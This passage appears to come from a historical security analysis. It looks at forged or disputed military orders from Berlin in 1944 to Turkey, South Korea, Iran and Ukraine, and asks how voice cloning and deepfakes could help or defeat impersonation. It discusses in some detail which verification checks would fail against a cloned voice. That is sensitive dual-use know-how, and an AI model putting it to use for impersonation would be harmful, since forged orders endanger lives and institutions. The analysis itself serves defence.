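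Hagen offered to find out more from Goebbels and advised Remer to carry out his orders in the meantime. This kept the plotters from becoming suspicious, but the battalion went on working for them for about two more hours. Hagen reached Goebbels at 17:25. Goebbels knew about the bomb but not about the coup, and called the battalion's orders impossible until Hagen pointed out that one of its companies was driving past the house. Hagen then sent Remer a message to come within 20 minutes. Otherwise Hagen would assume that Hase's men were holding Remer and have the SS storm the building. Remer arrived at 18:55, two minutes before the deadline.

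In Taylor's account, Remer told Goebbels that Hitler was dead, and Goebbels replied that he had spoken to Hitler a few minutes earlier. Goebbels put a priority call through to the Wolf's Lair and handed Remer the receiver. "Do you recognize my voice?" Hitler asked. Remer did, and stood to attention. Hitler put him in command of the troops in Berlin and ordered him to put down the coup. Taylor adds that Hitler made Remer a colonel on the spot, but a list that Heinemann cites dates the promotion order to 20 September, so the dialogue may be embellished too.

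Remer took the voice as proof both that Hitler was alive and that he was still in command. If Hitler was alive, the plotters' orders had lost their basis, whoever had signed them. And since nobody outranked him, Remer no longer had to weigh Hase's instructions against anyone else's. He had met Hitler only once, when he received a decoration in November 1943, but he must have known the voice well from the radio. Several other things made the call convincing:

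- Goebbels placed the call himself, to Hitler's headquarters. This made it much like a callback, although Remer had to trust him to have reached the right place.
- Remer could see Goebbels, whose face every German knew. Hagen, a friend he trusted, had arranged the meeting.
- The news that Hitler was alive matched what the radio was reporting, and the order was to defend the existing government.
- Hitler could answer questions, though Remer does not seem to have asked any.

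But Goebbels was not a neutral witness. The plotters' message said that party leaders were staging a coup. If that had been true, he would have been an obvious suspect, with good reason to put an impostor on the telephone. He had also alerted an SS unit, so Remer would have needed some courage to tell him that he did not believe the call.

Hitler used his voice in the same way for the whole country that night. He told radio listeners that he was speaking partly so that they could hear his voice and know he was unhurt (Hitler, 1944, *Rundfunkansprache zum Attentat vom 20. Juli 1944*).

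### Who put down the coup

Nazi propaganda credited Remer with saving the regime, and the story has lasted. Heinemann disputes it, largely because of the timing. By 19:00 Goebbels and Remer knew that the plotters were in the Bendlerblock, an army headquarters about ten minutes' walk from Goebbels's house. But Remer's first soldiers entered its courtyard only shortly before midnight, and Remer arrived after them.

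By then staff officers inside the building had ended the coup. Three lieutenant colonels, Franz Herber, Bolko von der Heyde and Karl Pridun, worked for Olbricht but knew nothing of the plot. Radio reports kept contradicting what he told them. At about 21:00 Herber and the others demanded an explanation, and Olbricht could not give a coherent one. Herber, whose department handled weapons, then put together an armed group. They exchanged fire with the plotters in the corridors, overpowered them and freed Fromm, who had Stauffenberg, Olbricht and two others shot. Remer's men, who had just arrived, provided the firing squad.

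Heinemann supports this with personnel files. The army promoted all three officers to colonel ahead of their turn, and Pridun's file describes his promotion as a special measure connected with 20 July. Apart from Remer and Hagen, the guard battalion received very little reward. After the war the three officers played down what they had done, while Remer campaigned for a neo-Nazi party and emphasized his own role.

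Remer's account also needs care because of the circumstances in which he first gave it. *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli* (Remer and Schlee, 1954) contains the report he wrote on 22 July 1944, when the regime was hunting for accomplices and he had just spent almost three hours carrying out the plotters' orders. That October Hitler's secretary, Martin Bormann, asked about those hours, because a court had heard that Remer went to Goebbels only after Hase gave him permission. The SS replied that Remer had behaved impeccably, but admitted that nobody had questioned him and gave Hagen much of the credit. By 1990, according to Taylor, Remer was saying that he had gone to warn Goebbels of the treason.

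Heinemann does not claim that three staff officers defeated the coup alone. The battalion eventually acted, and most districts had ignored the plotters' orders or carried them out half-heartedly. The call probably still mattered, because it deprived the plotters of troops who could have guarded their building against Herber's group. But the call is weak evidence that a voice on the telephone can stop a coup.

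### If either side had been able to clone a voice

The plotters would have had plenty of recordings to clone Hitler's voice from, but a clone would have been useless to a coup that began by announcing his death. They would have needed a different story, perhaps that he was wounded, had handed command to Witzleben and wanted the army to crush a party revolt. Soldiers would then have had reason to obey the plotters because of their oath to Hitler. If Remer had taken a call in the cloned voice at 16:10, Hagen might never have gone to Goebbels.

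If Hagen had gone anyway, Remer would have received two calls in the same voice with opposite orders, and he would probably have believed the one that Goebbels placed in front of him. A clone also could not have stopped Keitel from answering his telephone or the real Hitler from speaking on the radio. The plotters needed control of the switchboards and transmitters for that. If they had controlled the switchboards, they could even have connected Goebbels's call to their own false Hitler. Without that control, a clone might have gained them a few hours, which could still have made a difference because they had lost so many that day.

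If the bomb had killed Hitler, Goebbels could also have used a cloned voice to imitate him on the telephone to Remer and later on the radio. An officer who knew this was possible would have had good reason to distrust the genuine call, especially one that came through Goebbels. Remer might then have kept carrying out the orders he already had from Hase, which came from the plotters. Olbricht and Stauffenberg were already telling their staff that the radio news was a lie, and voice cloning would have made that claim more believable.

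If Remer had been suspicious, he could have asked Hitler about something from their meeting in November, or telephoned an officer he knew at the Wolf's Lair. Herber and his colleagues would have been harder to mislead because they did not rely on recognising a voice. When the radio made them suspicious, they went to Olbricht and asked what was going on, and he had no good answer.

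## Martial law orders in Turkey in 2016 and South Korea in 2024

On the evening of 15 July 2016, a group of Turkish officers tried to overthrow the government of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Like the Berlin plotters of 1944, they sent their orders over the army's own system, from a headquarters they had partly taken over. Their troops killed some 250 civilians, and the coup had failed by the next morning. In Seoul in December 2024, by contrast, South Korea's president himself sent troops to parliament, and some of the officers who received orders that night stalled or refused.

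Most of the Turkish evidence comes from indictments and from official testimony given after the coup, so it needs to be read with care. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in Pennsylvania, who replied that Erdoğan had staged the coup himself. In *İddianamelerde 15 Temmuz Darbe Girişimi ve FETÖ*, Uzun, Akgün and Yücel (2017) summarise the main indictments for a think tank close to the government. Prosecutors also say that the plotters destroyed some evidence by burning memory disks that held recordings from the General Staff headquarters in Ankara, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Recordings of Turkey's coup night were burned by putschists*.

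### Three messages from the General Staff

The Turkish military sends written orders over its Message and Document Delivery System, or MEDAS. Hürriyet Daily News' *The moment the coup attempt started to foil*, a column based on the indictments, describes three messages that Brigadier General Mehmet Partigöç signed on the night of the coup attempt. The first, "Appointments", went out at 21:28 and gave plotters posts that other officers already held. It also gave Partigöç a post that did not exist, assistant to the deputy chief of staff. The second, "Participations", went out at 21:53 and contained units' instructions for the coup. In the third, the "Martial Law Directive" of 22:21, a "Peace at Home Council" announced that it had taken power and ordered all units to apply martial law at once.

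Kilford (2018) writes in *The Night That Shook a Nation* that Partigöç released all three messages at 21:21, but Uzun and colleagues also give 22:21 for the directive.

The directive dissolved parliament, removed the government, ended political party activity and put the police under martial law commanders. It came with lists of appointments, including 84 martial law commanders and 413 people for the martial law courts. The plotters wrote that the armed forces had taken power within the chain of command, which made the directive a defection order. The claim was plausible in Turkey. *15 Temmuz Darbe Girişimi Başarılı Olsaydı!*, an article in the Turkish magazine Kriter, notes that the chief of the General Staff and the force commanders themselves formed the ruling council after the 1980 coup.

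The messages came from the real headquarters, over the real system, in the name of Partigöç, an officer who worked there. He ran the department that planned personnel matters, so a list of appointments from him may have looked routine. The messages would have passed any authentication, but neither he nor anyone above him in the army had the right to declare martial law or dissolve parliament, because the Turkish constitution forbids anyone to exercise a state power that it does not grant.

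The messages had two formal faults. The first was their urgency level, "Thunderbolt", which was the highest. Recipients understood it to mean that a message came from the chief of staff or on his behalf, and a brigadier had no authority to use it after working hours. MEDAS evidently delivered the messages anyway, so the rule could help only if recipients remembered it. Software could have enforced the rule by holding such a message until a second authorised officer released it, although two plotters working together could have got round that.

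The second fault was the directive's signature, which gave the title "Chairman of the Peace at Home Council" without a name or rank. According to *Kriter*, Partigöç and the colonel who had drafted the text were named in separate blocks for the drafting and clearing officers. Earlier drafts had named General Hulusi Akar, the chief of the General Staff, as chairman, but the plotters left his name out because he refused to join them.

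Akar testified that Major General Mehmet Dişli came to his office at about 21:00, told him the operation was starting and tried to persuade him to lead it. When he refused, the plotters tied his hands, and at about 23:00 they flew him to Akıncı air base outside Ankara. There a rear admiral read him the coup declaration and asked him to read it on television. Dişli denied Akar's account and said the plotters had also forced him to go to Akıncı at gunpoint.

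If Akar's testimony is right, the plotters badly wanted his voice and could not get it by force. With a voice clone, they could have broadcast the declaration on the radio in his voice, or called the army commanders one by one, without his consent, while he sat handcuffed in his office.

The pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak printed Partigöç's statement to prosecutors, which gave a different account of the messages. He said his branch chief had phoned to tell him that an aide to General Yaşar Güler, the deputy chief of staff, had brought several messages to send. Partigöç said he went to Güler's office to confirm this, but Güler was not there, and a clerk said someone had taken him out of the barracks. Partigöç said he then told the branch chief to do whatever the order required.

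There are good reasons to doubt Partigöç's account. Another brigadier said Partigöç had given him the coup memorandum and a martial law post the day before, and in 2019 an Ankara court sentenced Partigöç to life in prison. Even in his own version, he tried to check an extraordinary order, found that the supposed sender had disappeared in suspicious circumstances, and let the messages go out anyway.

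### How General Dündar found out

General Ümit Dündar commanded the First Army, based in Istanbul. According to the *Hürriyet Daily News* column, he was the first commander to notice the inconsistencies in the messages, and he ordered his units not to obey them. Kilford writes that Dündar's staff alerted him to the messages and that he questioned them at once.

Dündar gave a different account to a parliamentary commission three months later. According to his testimony in the parliamentary record, TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2016), he was at home at about 21:40 when Istanbul's police chief called to ask about soldiers acting strangely in two districts. The police chief soon called again about armed soldiers on the Bosphorus Bridge. Dündar said he knew nothing about either report. He set off for the bridge at about 22:20 in civilian clothes, with a driver and one bodyguard.

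On the way he tried to report to his superiors, ringing the land forces' chief of staff, the land forces' commander, then Güler and finally Akar. None answered, which worried him more. At the bridge he drove towards the soldiers, hoping to talk them out of it, but turned back when they fired into the air. By about 22:45 he knew that parts of five units in the city had joined in.

Dündar learned of the directive only then. He rang his two corps commanders outside Istanbul, at Çorlu and Gelibolu, to ask whether their troops were moving. The general at Çorlu said he had received the plotters' "fake order", and Dündar was now certain that he faced a coup. Both generals told him they would not carry out the order.

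Dündar's testimony is the better source for what he did, and in it he mentioned neither the urgency level nor the missing name. The column quotes an unnamed senior source who thought that many units might have been deceived, at least at first, if Partigöç had got the formalities right, which may be true of officers other than Dündar. He was suspicious before he heard of any message, because armed soldiers were on a bridge in his area without his knowledge and none of his superiors could be reached.

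Dündar gave both corps a legitimate order by telephone to keep their troops in barracks and on no account come to Istanbul. Meanwhile, a colonel told the others in the plotters' WhatsApp group that the same two corps had orders to reinforce the coup in Istanbul. A unit from Lüleburgaz, in the Çorlu corps, set out but got no further than the motorway toll gates. An impostor imitating Dündar's voice could have ordered the corps to come. In a coup whose plotters needed loyal troops to stay away, an impostor could have given the same order Dündar gave.

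Dündar also decided against bringing a loyal armoured brigade into the city. Crowds were already in the streets resisting the coup, and the soldiers would have struggled to prove to them which side they were on.

The authority to give orders was also unclear on the loyal side. Dündar told a lieutenant general in Ankara to take charge of operations there. When a member of the commission asked Dündar in what capacity he had done so, he answered that he had been the most senior land forces officer among those he could contact. Erdoğan made Dündar acting chief of the General Staff only at about half past six in the morning, by telephone.

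### Cutting off the real commanders

Dündar's four calls were in effect callbacks to people who could have told him whether the army had taken power. They failed because the plotters were removing those people, and Akar and Güler were already prisoners. The plotters also seized General Salih Zeki Çolak, the commander of the land forces. He had come to headquarters because Akar's aide told him, "Our commander is waiting." The aide really was calling from Akar's office, but he belonged to the plot. Soldiers killed one of Çolak's bodyguards as they tried to seize him.

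They nearly caught Dündar too. Four or five men searched his house 15 or 20 minutes after he left. His aide, who later fled, called his bodyguard several times that evening to find out where Dündar was.

In *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group*, @trbrtc and @hasavrat (2016) translated the plotters' messages from a leaked video and from screenshots published by Al Jazeera's Turkish service. A major created the group at 21:15 to coordinate units in Istanbul and pass their reports to Ankara. He introduced himself by name and rank and added the others by telephone number. The group was therefore a command channel with hardly any authentication, and an officer loyal to the government who picked up a member's unlocked phone could have given orders in it.

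From 22:09, members repeatedly urged each other to seize the First Army commander, Dündar. At 22:17 one reported that Dündar kept calling the commander of the Kuleli military school. A minute later, a colonel told another officer not to answer his phone, and at 22:19 two more members wrote that they were ignoring calls from superiors. Daily Sabah's *Coup plotters' messages shed light on a dark night* (2016) adds that they warned each other not to obey loyal superiors who ordered them to lay down their arms. Later a major wrote that he had invited Dündar to Kuleli by pretending that he could not control one of his officers. Dündar apparently was not deceived, and the plotters never caught him.

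The plotters prevented Dündar from giving them a countermand by not answering his call, but they also gave him a warning. An unanswered callback can protect a caller who treats silence as a reason not to obey. Voice cloning weakens this protection because whoever took Akar's phone could now answer it in his voice and assure Dündar that all was well. To guard against this, Dündar would need to ask for something that the plotters could not take from Akar along with his phone, or call people outside the headquarters, as he did when he called his corps commanders.

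The air force received a false countermand before the first MEDAS message. Akar had learned of a possible plot that afternoon and grounded all military aircraft. According to Uzun and colleagues, the plotters used an air show in Antalya as a pretext to get flights allowed again, and from 20:05 they told their supporters in the air force that other, uncleared flights could also go ahead.

General Abidin Ünal, the air force commander, was at a wedding in Istanbul and learned of the coup late. Before the plotters captured him, he sent out an order, which Kilford quotes. He warned that the plotters had taken the air force's operations centre in Ankara, that orders from there were not legal, and that only orders he gave through the centre at Eskişehir counted. He also had a colonel cut off the Ankara centre's electricity, computers and telephones.

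Ünal was cancelling a whole channel, as an army cancels a captured code table, so that squadrons did not have to judge each message on its merits. This worked because loyal officers controlled Eskişehir, though only narrowly. A colonel had arrived there at 22:25, found the brigadier general on duty doing nothing to stop the plotters' aircraft, and had him removed. The method is also risky, because a forger might send the same kind of order, telling units to ignore headquarters and listen only to someone else.

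### The president on a telephone screen

At 00:13 the plotters forced a state television presenter at gunpoint to read their declaration. Kilford thinks a senior general should have read it, and suggests that the lack of a known leader hurt the coup.

Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk, a private channel, at 00:26. The presenter Hande Fırat had reached his private secretary an hour earlier, then called back to offer a live interview. Erdoğan called her on FaceTime, and she held her phone up to the studio camera while he spoke for about five minutes. He blamed a small minority in the armed forces and told people to go into the streets. The call proved that the plotters had not captured or killed him, just as Hitler's broadcast in 1944 had proved that he was still alive.

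Viewers of Erdoğan's video call saw a small, moving picture of a man in an unknown place, so they had to take some of it on trust. Fırat had better evidence that the caller was Erdoğan, because she had spoken with his secretary beforehand. Plotters could dismiss a similar call today as a fake, and many viewers would be unable to tell whether it was. A text message in Erdoğan's name also went out over the Turkcell network, calling on customers to take to the streets, but it was much weaker evidence of who sent it than the video call was.

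Dündar said on television at 00:52 that the coup was the work of a small group. He then arranged for other commanders to do the same. The governor's office gave television stations the telephone numbers of two army commanders and the two corps commanders, and the stations rang them and put them on the air. Because the stations called numbers from an official source, an outsider could not simply have telephoned in with a cloned voice. A forger would also have had to imitate or silence all of the commanders, who were in different places.

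### Telephone orders in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television late on 3 December 2024, so his officers had little reason to doubt where their orders came from. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, according to Kim's (2026) Associated Press report, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. Lawmakers broke through and voted within hours to end martial law.

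Officers later testified that Yoon also gave orders by telephone. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, told a parliamentary committee on 10 December that Yoon had called him on a secure line. Kwak said Yoon told him that the lawmakers did not yet seem to have a quorum, and ordered him to break down the door and drag out the people inside. Kwak discussed the order with the commander at the scene, who objected, and Kwak then stopped the troops from going further.

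Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command described a similar order to the Constitutional Court in February 2025. He said his commander had told him to go in and bring the lawmakers out. Cho asked the commander to reconsider, and told reinforcements on their way to the assembly not to cross a bridge over the Han River.

Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag lawmakers out. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, testified that he himself had wanted agents (*yowon*), not lawmakers (*uiwon*), brought out of the building. The two words sound alike in Korean. Even a secure line leaves nothing to settle such a dispute unless someone records the call.

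An order to drag elected lawmakers out of parliament during a vote sounds illegal whoever gives it, so Kwak and Cho would probably have balked at a forged one too. Delaying also helped, because the lawmakers needed only enough time to vote. A stand-down order would have given the officers neither advantage, because it looks innocent and officers who wait are already obeying it.

In April 2025 South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, finding that his martial law decree had no legal grounds and had not followed the required procedures. The court also found that the assembly was able to vote in time partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

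On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year prison sentence in a separate case. Shortly before declaring martial law, he had called 11 cabinet members to his office, and several testified that he had simply informed them of his decision. He had called nine others too late or not at all. The courts found that he had violated the ministers' right to deliberate, then falsified the official proclamation to hide this and later destroyed it. They also convicted him of using presidential security forces to resist arrest.

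A commander on the telephone that night could not have known how the cabinet meeting had gone. If he had asked for the paperwork a few days later, he might have received a document that the president had authorized but whose contents were false.

Yoon has also received a life sentence for rebellion, the most serious charge, and had appealed by the time of the July ruling. On 26 November 2026, the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in a smaller case, for perjury. The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) reports that prosecutors had accused him of lying when he testified that he had planned a cabinet meeting before his prime minister suggested one. The court held that suspicion alone could not establish guilt.

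## False summonses and calls to defect: Iran in 2025 and 2026, with earlier cases

Early on 13 June 2025, Israel began a surprise air campaign against Iran. One of the first strikes hit a bunker where General Amir Ali Hajizadeh was meeting his senior staff. He commanded the aerospace force of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which controls Iran's ballistic missiles. The strike killed him and several of his top officers. Israeli officials have since said that a false summons brought them there. If so, an enemy sent the summons from outside the chain of command, whereas the Turkish and South Korean orders came from inside it.

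A false summons differs from a forged order to stand down or defect, but the forger must still get officers to act on a message they believe comes from their own side. The aim was also close to that of a stand-down order, because a missile force may not fire if its commanders are dead.

### Who called the meeting?

On the day of the strike, the Israeli claim was vague. Ynet's *'We knew they would meet'* quotes an Israeli security official who told Fox News that Israel had studied the commanders and used what it learned to influence their behaviour. "We knew this would lead them to meet," he said, adding that Israel also knew how to keep them there. He didn't mention a forged message. The Israeli military said only that its intelligence had found the commanders meeting to coordinate a possible attack on Israel. Finding them would have required surveillance but no deception.

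Three days later Amit Segal, a commentator for Israel's Channel 12, gave a more specific version on a podcast, saying that Israel had faked a phone call summoning 20 senior staff members to a particular bunker in Tehran. Israeli sources confirmed this to The JC (2025), a British Jewish newspaper. Other sources told the paper that the deception began days before the strike, with false communications sent through Iranian channels, and that the bunker was outside Tehran.

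ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, interviewed 10 current and former Israeli intelligence officials. It reported that Israeli hackers sent top commanders a fake message early in the air attack, and that the strike killed 20 people, including three chiefs of staff. The difference in timing matters because a message sent after the first bombs fell would hardly have needed a pretext. JNS, a Jewish news agency, mentions a "sophisticated deception operation" whose details will stay classified for years.

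Iranian officials gave a different account. In *A miscalculation by Iran led to Israeli strikes’ extensive toll, officials say*, a New York Times report from the day of the attack, Fassihi cites half a dozen senior officials and two members of the Guards. She reports that Hajizadeh and his staff ignored a directive against gathering in one place and held an emergency war meeting at a base in Tehran. The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, published that August and based on interviews in both countries, also reports that Hajizadeh assembled the team himself, to monitor intelligence about possible Israeli strikes.

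Both accounts could be partly right. Commanders who obeyed a false summons would also have been breaking the rule against gathering, and the officials who survived might never have learned why the dead men met. A Wall Street Journal account, which draws on 18 current and former Israeli and American officials and was republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima (2025), is harder to reconcile with a summons. In that account, Iran's air commanders suddenly began to move as the Israeli aircraft approached, and the Israelis watching feared that the commanders had discovered the plan and would scatter. Instead they gathered in one place, which amazed the Israeli high command. If Israel had just summoned them there, the Israelis watching should have expected it, unless very few of them knew about the deception.

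Israel may also have prompted the meeting without forging anything, which would fit what the official told Fox News. It did something similar in the 2026 war. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Israeli strikes pushed Iranian security forces to regroup at sports complexes, which Israel then bombed, killing hundreds.

The Israeli accounts warrant caution because Israel has used publicity to mislead the Guards before. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran operations in 2025 released deliberately to confuse Tehran* reports an explanation that David Barnea, who headed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in June 2025, gave to a closed audience in October 2026. He said the Mossad had released videos of its agents at work inside Iran because he wanted the Guards to arrest so many people that they could not pick out the real agents. A story about a fake phone call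 could be similarly useful, since any Iranian commander who believes it has a reason to doubt the next genuine summons. Iranian officials also had a motive to leave a summons out of their accounts, since blaming dead men for carelessness may be less embarrassing than admitting that an enemy was using their communications.

Some kind of deception seems likely, since an Israeli official hinted at it within hours and several news organisations later heard about it from their own sources. But those sources may all have been repeating the same few people, and they disagree on whether the deception was a call or a message.

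### The familiar voice

None of these accounts mentions a cloned voice. Only Israel National News describes the voice at all. Relaying a report by Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, it says the invitation was forged but the voice that delivered it was familiar enough to convince the commanders. Ynet's *Israel used DNA, fake phone calls* relays the same report and describes a very convincing fake call, but does not mention a familiar voice, so someone may have added that detail when rewriting the story.

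The original report has other problems. Both retellings give conflicting dates for the death of General Ali Shadmani, who took over Iran's wartime headquarters after Israel killed his predecessor on 13 June. They place his death four days after his predecessor's and also on 27 June. Israel announced Shadmani's death on 17 June.

Even if the voice was familiar, it may not have been synthetic. A mimic could have made the call, an editor could have spliced together old recordings, or the caller could have been a real colleague working for Israel. The same report claims that an agent led the Guards' intelligence chief to a safe house, where Israel killed him. If Israel had agents that close to the commanders, it might not have needed voice-cloning software.

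No account names the person who supposedly called the meeting, so it is impossible to say which check failed. Hajizadeh's deputies would have taken a call from him as an order, but he would have needed an order from a superior. If the forgers were already inside Iran's channels, a callback over the same network might have reached the forgers. A callback by another route, or a code from a table that Israel had not stolen, would have had a better chance of exposing them.

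The directive against gathering would have protected the commanders even if nobody verified the caller's identity, because it forbade the meeting no matter who ordered it. But officers expect a superior to be able to waive a rule in an emergency, so an impostor who can pass for the superior can waive it too. A unit could close this gap by requiring two people to approve any exception.

A false summons is also easier for a forger than a false stand-down order, because it only has to convince people until they arrive. A stand-down order has to convince them for as long as the forger needs them to stay put, and the real commander may cancel it in the meantime. The law of war generally treats a false summons as a permissible ruse.

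The commanders' deaths presumably weakened Iran's response, but nobody has separated their effect from that of other Israeli attacks. Segal said the deaths left nobody to order the opening salvo of 1,000 missiles that Iran had threatened. Iran did respond that day, but fired only about 100 missiles in its first waves. Two members of the Guards told Fassihi that Israeli strikes on the missile bases had made it impossible to move missiles quickly from storage to the launch pads. According to ProPublica, Israeli analysts thought a commando raid on one launcher had delayed the response by making the Iranians fear for the others.

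### Threats to Iranian generals

Within hours of the first strikes, Persian speakers working for Israel's security services began calling senior Iranian officials on their mobile phones. *Israeli warning call to top Iranian general*, a Washington Post report (Strobel, Mekhennet and Torbati, 2025), cites an estimate that they contacted more than 20 people in positions of power. The newspaper obtained a recording of one call, nearly four minutes long, to a general in the Guards. The caller told him, "you have 12 hours to escape with your wife and child," and also gave him 12 hours to record a video disowning the government. When the general asked how to send it, the caller promised him the name of a Telegram account.

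The caller told the general he was calling from the country that had killed three of Iran's top security figures two hours earlier, rather than posing as anybody's superior. He named the three but was wrong about one, Ali Shamkhani, who survived with serious injuries.

The checks that expose a forged order, such as a callback or a code table, would not have helped the general. They could only have confirmed that the caller was not his commander, which the caller had already made clear. The general needed to know whether Israel could kill him and whether it would, and that morning's strikes had largely shown that it could.

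The call was a demand to defect rather than a defection order, because it relied on a threat. An officer who gives in to a threat knows he is betraying his side and may keep cooperating for as long as he is afraid, whereas one who obeys a forged order thinks he is doing his duty and will normally stop once he learns the truth.

False summonses and calls to defect also differ in how likely the victim is to report them. An officer who suspects a forged order can ask a colleague about it without much risk, but a general whom the Mossad has phoned may keep quiet because his government could wonder why the Mossad chose him. After the war, according to The New York Times, Iran quietly arrested or confined dozens of people from the military, the intelligence services and the government on suspicion of spying for Israel.

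The Israelis also left letters under some officials' doors and contacted others through their wives. A senior Israeli defence official told NPR for *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026) that Israel later sent officials videos of its bombing of Evin prison in Tehran. The calls may have begun before the war. Kandemir (2026), in *İranlı eski bakandan Mossad iddiası! Yaptıkları konuşmayı anlattı*, reports that Javad Owji, a former Iranian oil minister, said the Mossad had called him before it attacked Iran's gas pipelines in 2024.

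The known results are modest. Strobel and colleagues could not establish whether the general made the video, and one of their sources believed he was still in Iran. Western security officials had seen no signs of defections among senior officers. But the callers also wanted to frighten second- and third-tier officials out of replacing the dead, and one person familiar with the operation, who had an interest in saying so, claimed that the more serious candidates were refusing. Shadmani did take his predecessor's job and was dead within days. His death must have discouraged others more than the calls did.

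Software could make many more such calls and fabricate the general's video without his help. Forged signs that others are defecting might also persuade people who would not give in to a threat. But the calls frightened the officials because Israel had just killed people they knew, and software alone could not have produced that fear.

### Appeals to every soldier with a phone

On the morning of 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began a new war against Iran, users of a Persian prayer-time app called BadeSaba received a series of alerts. Schneier (2026), in *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*, quotes a WIRED report that the first arrived at 9:52, shortly after the first explosions, and the rest followed over a 30-minute period. The first alert read "Help has arrived". Later alerts, given in English in Hackread's *Popular Iranian App BadeSaba was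 Hacked*, told soldiers to lay down their weapons and join a "liberation army", and promised amnesty to those who stopped fighting. Gerut (2026), citing the security firm Flashpoint, mentions a call for a "People's Army", which may be another translation of the same phrase.

Nobody claimed responsibility at first. Less than two weeks later, a senior Israeli defence official told NPR that Israel had hacked the app to urge Iranian soldiers to defect.

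These alerts were not forged orders either, since no soldier would expect his commander to use a prayer app to tell him to join a liberation army. But the hackers did exploit users' trust in the app. A phone shows such an alert under the app's name, so its owner cannot easily tell whether the developers or an intruder wrote it. If the hackers had taken over an app that the Iranian army used for announcements, they could have sent a false stand-down order the same way.

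WIRED reported more than 5 million downloads of the app from Google's app store, while *Information warfare in Iran* (Olejnik, 2026) gives 37 million installations. Other app stores could account for part of the gap. Neither number shows how many people saw the alerts or how many of them were soldiers. As a reader pointed out under Schneier's post, WIRED also reported that the authorities had blocked the internet for most Iranians, which makes it unclear how the alerts got through.

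Olejnik, a security researcher who had warned of this kind of attack in a 2024 book, considers push notifications more effective than leaflets dropped from aircraft. They arrive faster, and soldiers can read them without being seen picking up a leaflet. Neither Olejnik nor NPR reports that any soldiers deserted in response. Olejnik doubts that such messages and bombing alone can bring down a regime. He also thinks the hackers must have had access to the app's systems for weeks or months beforehand.

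*We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes another campaign, in which a network of false accounts on X urged Iranians to revolt, partly with AI-generated material. At least some of the network's activity coincided with the Israeli strikes of June 2025. Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon (2025) report that posts in Persian appeared in the hours before Israel bombed Evin prison on 23 June. Citizen Lab found little sign that ordinary users engaged with the network's posts. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, possibly through paid promotion, but a view means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen. Citizen Lab thinks an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor probably ran the network. The official who spoke to NPR denied this.

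### False alarms in Israel and Korea

Israelis received false messages too, apparently during the June 2025 war. Ynet's *Israel warns of fake calls posing as Home Front Command missile warning* reports dozens of complaints in 24 hours about automated calls that seemed to come from the Home Front Command, the military branch that tells civilians when to take shelter. Ynet's *Fake calls in the name of Home Front Command circulating to Israelis* reports that the calls told people to "prepare for emergency" and that some sent them to a website for instructions. Israeli officials blamed Iran and its proxies.

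The callers did not need to clone anyone's voice, since people expect a recorded warning to sound impersonal. The calls were convincing mainly because of the number displayed. Israel's cyber authority responded by stating that the Home Front Command does not telephone people with instructions unless they have contacted it first. Anyone who knows this rule can hang up without judging the voice or the number. The rule resembles General Ünal's order in 2016 to disregard everything from the captured operations centre in Ankara, except that the Israelis could state theirs in peacetime and keep it in force.

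A false evacuation order sent to American military families in South Korea failed even faster. On 21 September 2017, during a tense period with North Korea, some service members and relatives received texts and Facebook messages saying the US military had ordered non-combatants to evacuate. Stars and Stripes (2017), a newspaper for the American armed forces, reports that a warning about the false message spread through the chain of command and social media within an hour. The command knew of only a handful of recipients and had no reports of anyone doing more than notifying the authorities.

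Unlike most targets of forged orders, the families had some idea of how a real evacuation would begin and whom to ask about it, because the military rehearsed evacuations twice a year. They also had good reason to ask, since no real evacuation had taken place since the Korean War, whereas a forged order for something routine might have taken longer to expose.

The command could count only people who came forward, so a family that quietly prepared to leave would not appear in its record. Many of those who did come forward said that the message had vanished as soon as they unlocked their phones. Still, a mass departure would have been hard to miss, and it might have alarmed North Korea, which could have taken it as preparation for an attack.

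### The Zelensky and Zaluzhny deepfakes

The clearest attempts to give soldiers AI-forged orders come from Ukraine. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a deepfake video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. They also put a surrender message in the channel's news ticker. Because the president is commander-in-chief, the video was a forged order for the whole army to stand down.

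The forgery was poor. The head did not fit the body properly, and Ukrainians noticed that the voice sounded wrong. But a better video would probably have failed too. Ukrainian officials had publicly warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a fake. Zelensky had been addressing the country by video every day, and he responded to the forgery with a genuine video the same day. The order also contradicted what he had been saying since the invasion began. No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

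In November 2023, deepfake videos circulated on social media in which General Valerii Zaluzhny, then commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, seemed to turn against Zelensky and call for resistance to him. These came closer to a defection order, because soldiers who believed them would have thought their highest commander wanted them to oppose the president. The forgers also chose a more plausible moment, just after the two men had disagreed in public about whether the war had reached a stalemate. Ukrainian officials denounced the videos as fakes, and no unit is known to have acted on them.

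Neither forgery arrived over a military command channel. A battalion commander who sees the president surrender on a website can check with his brigade before acting, and he has time because the order concerns everybody. If he gets the same order by telephone in his brigade commander's cloned voice, with details about his own positions, it seems to come from the person he would normally ask for confirmation.

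### Few recipients or many

The table compares the cases. In several of them the sender made no claim to be the recipients' superior, and the first remains disputed.

| Case | Known or likely reach | Apparent sender | Time to exposure | Known effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summons to Guards commanders, 2025 | About 20 commanders | Unknown, but on their own side | After the strike | The commanders met and died; the role of a summons is uncertain |
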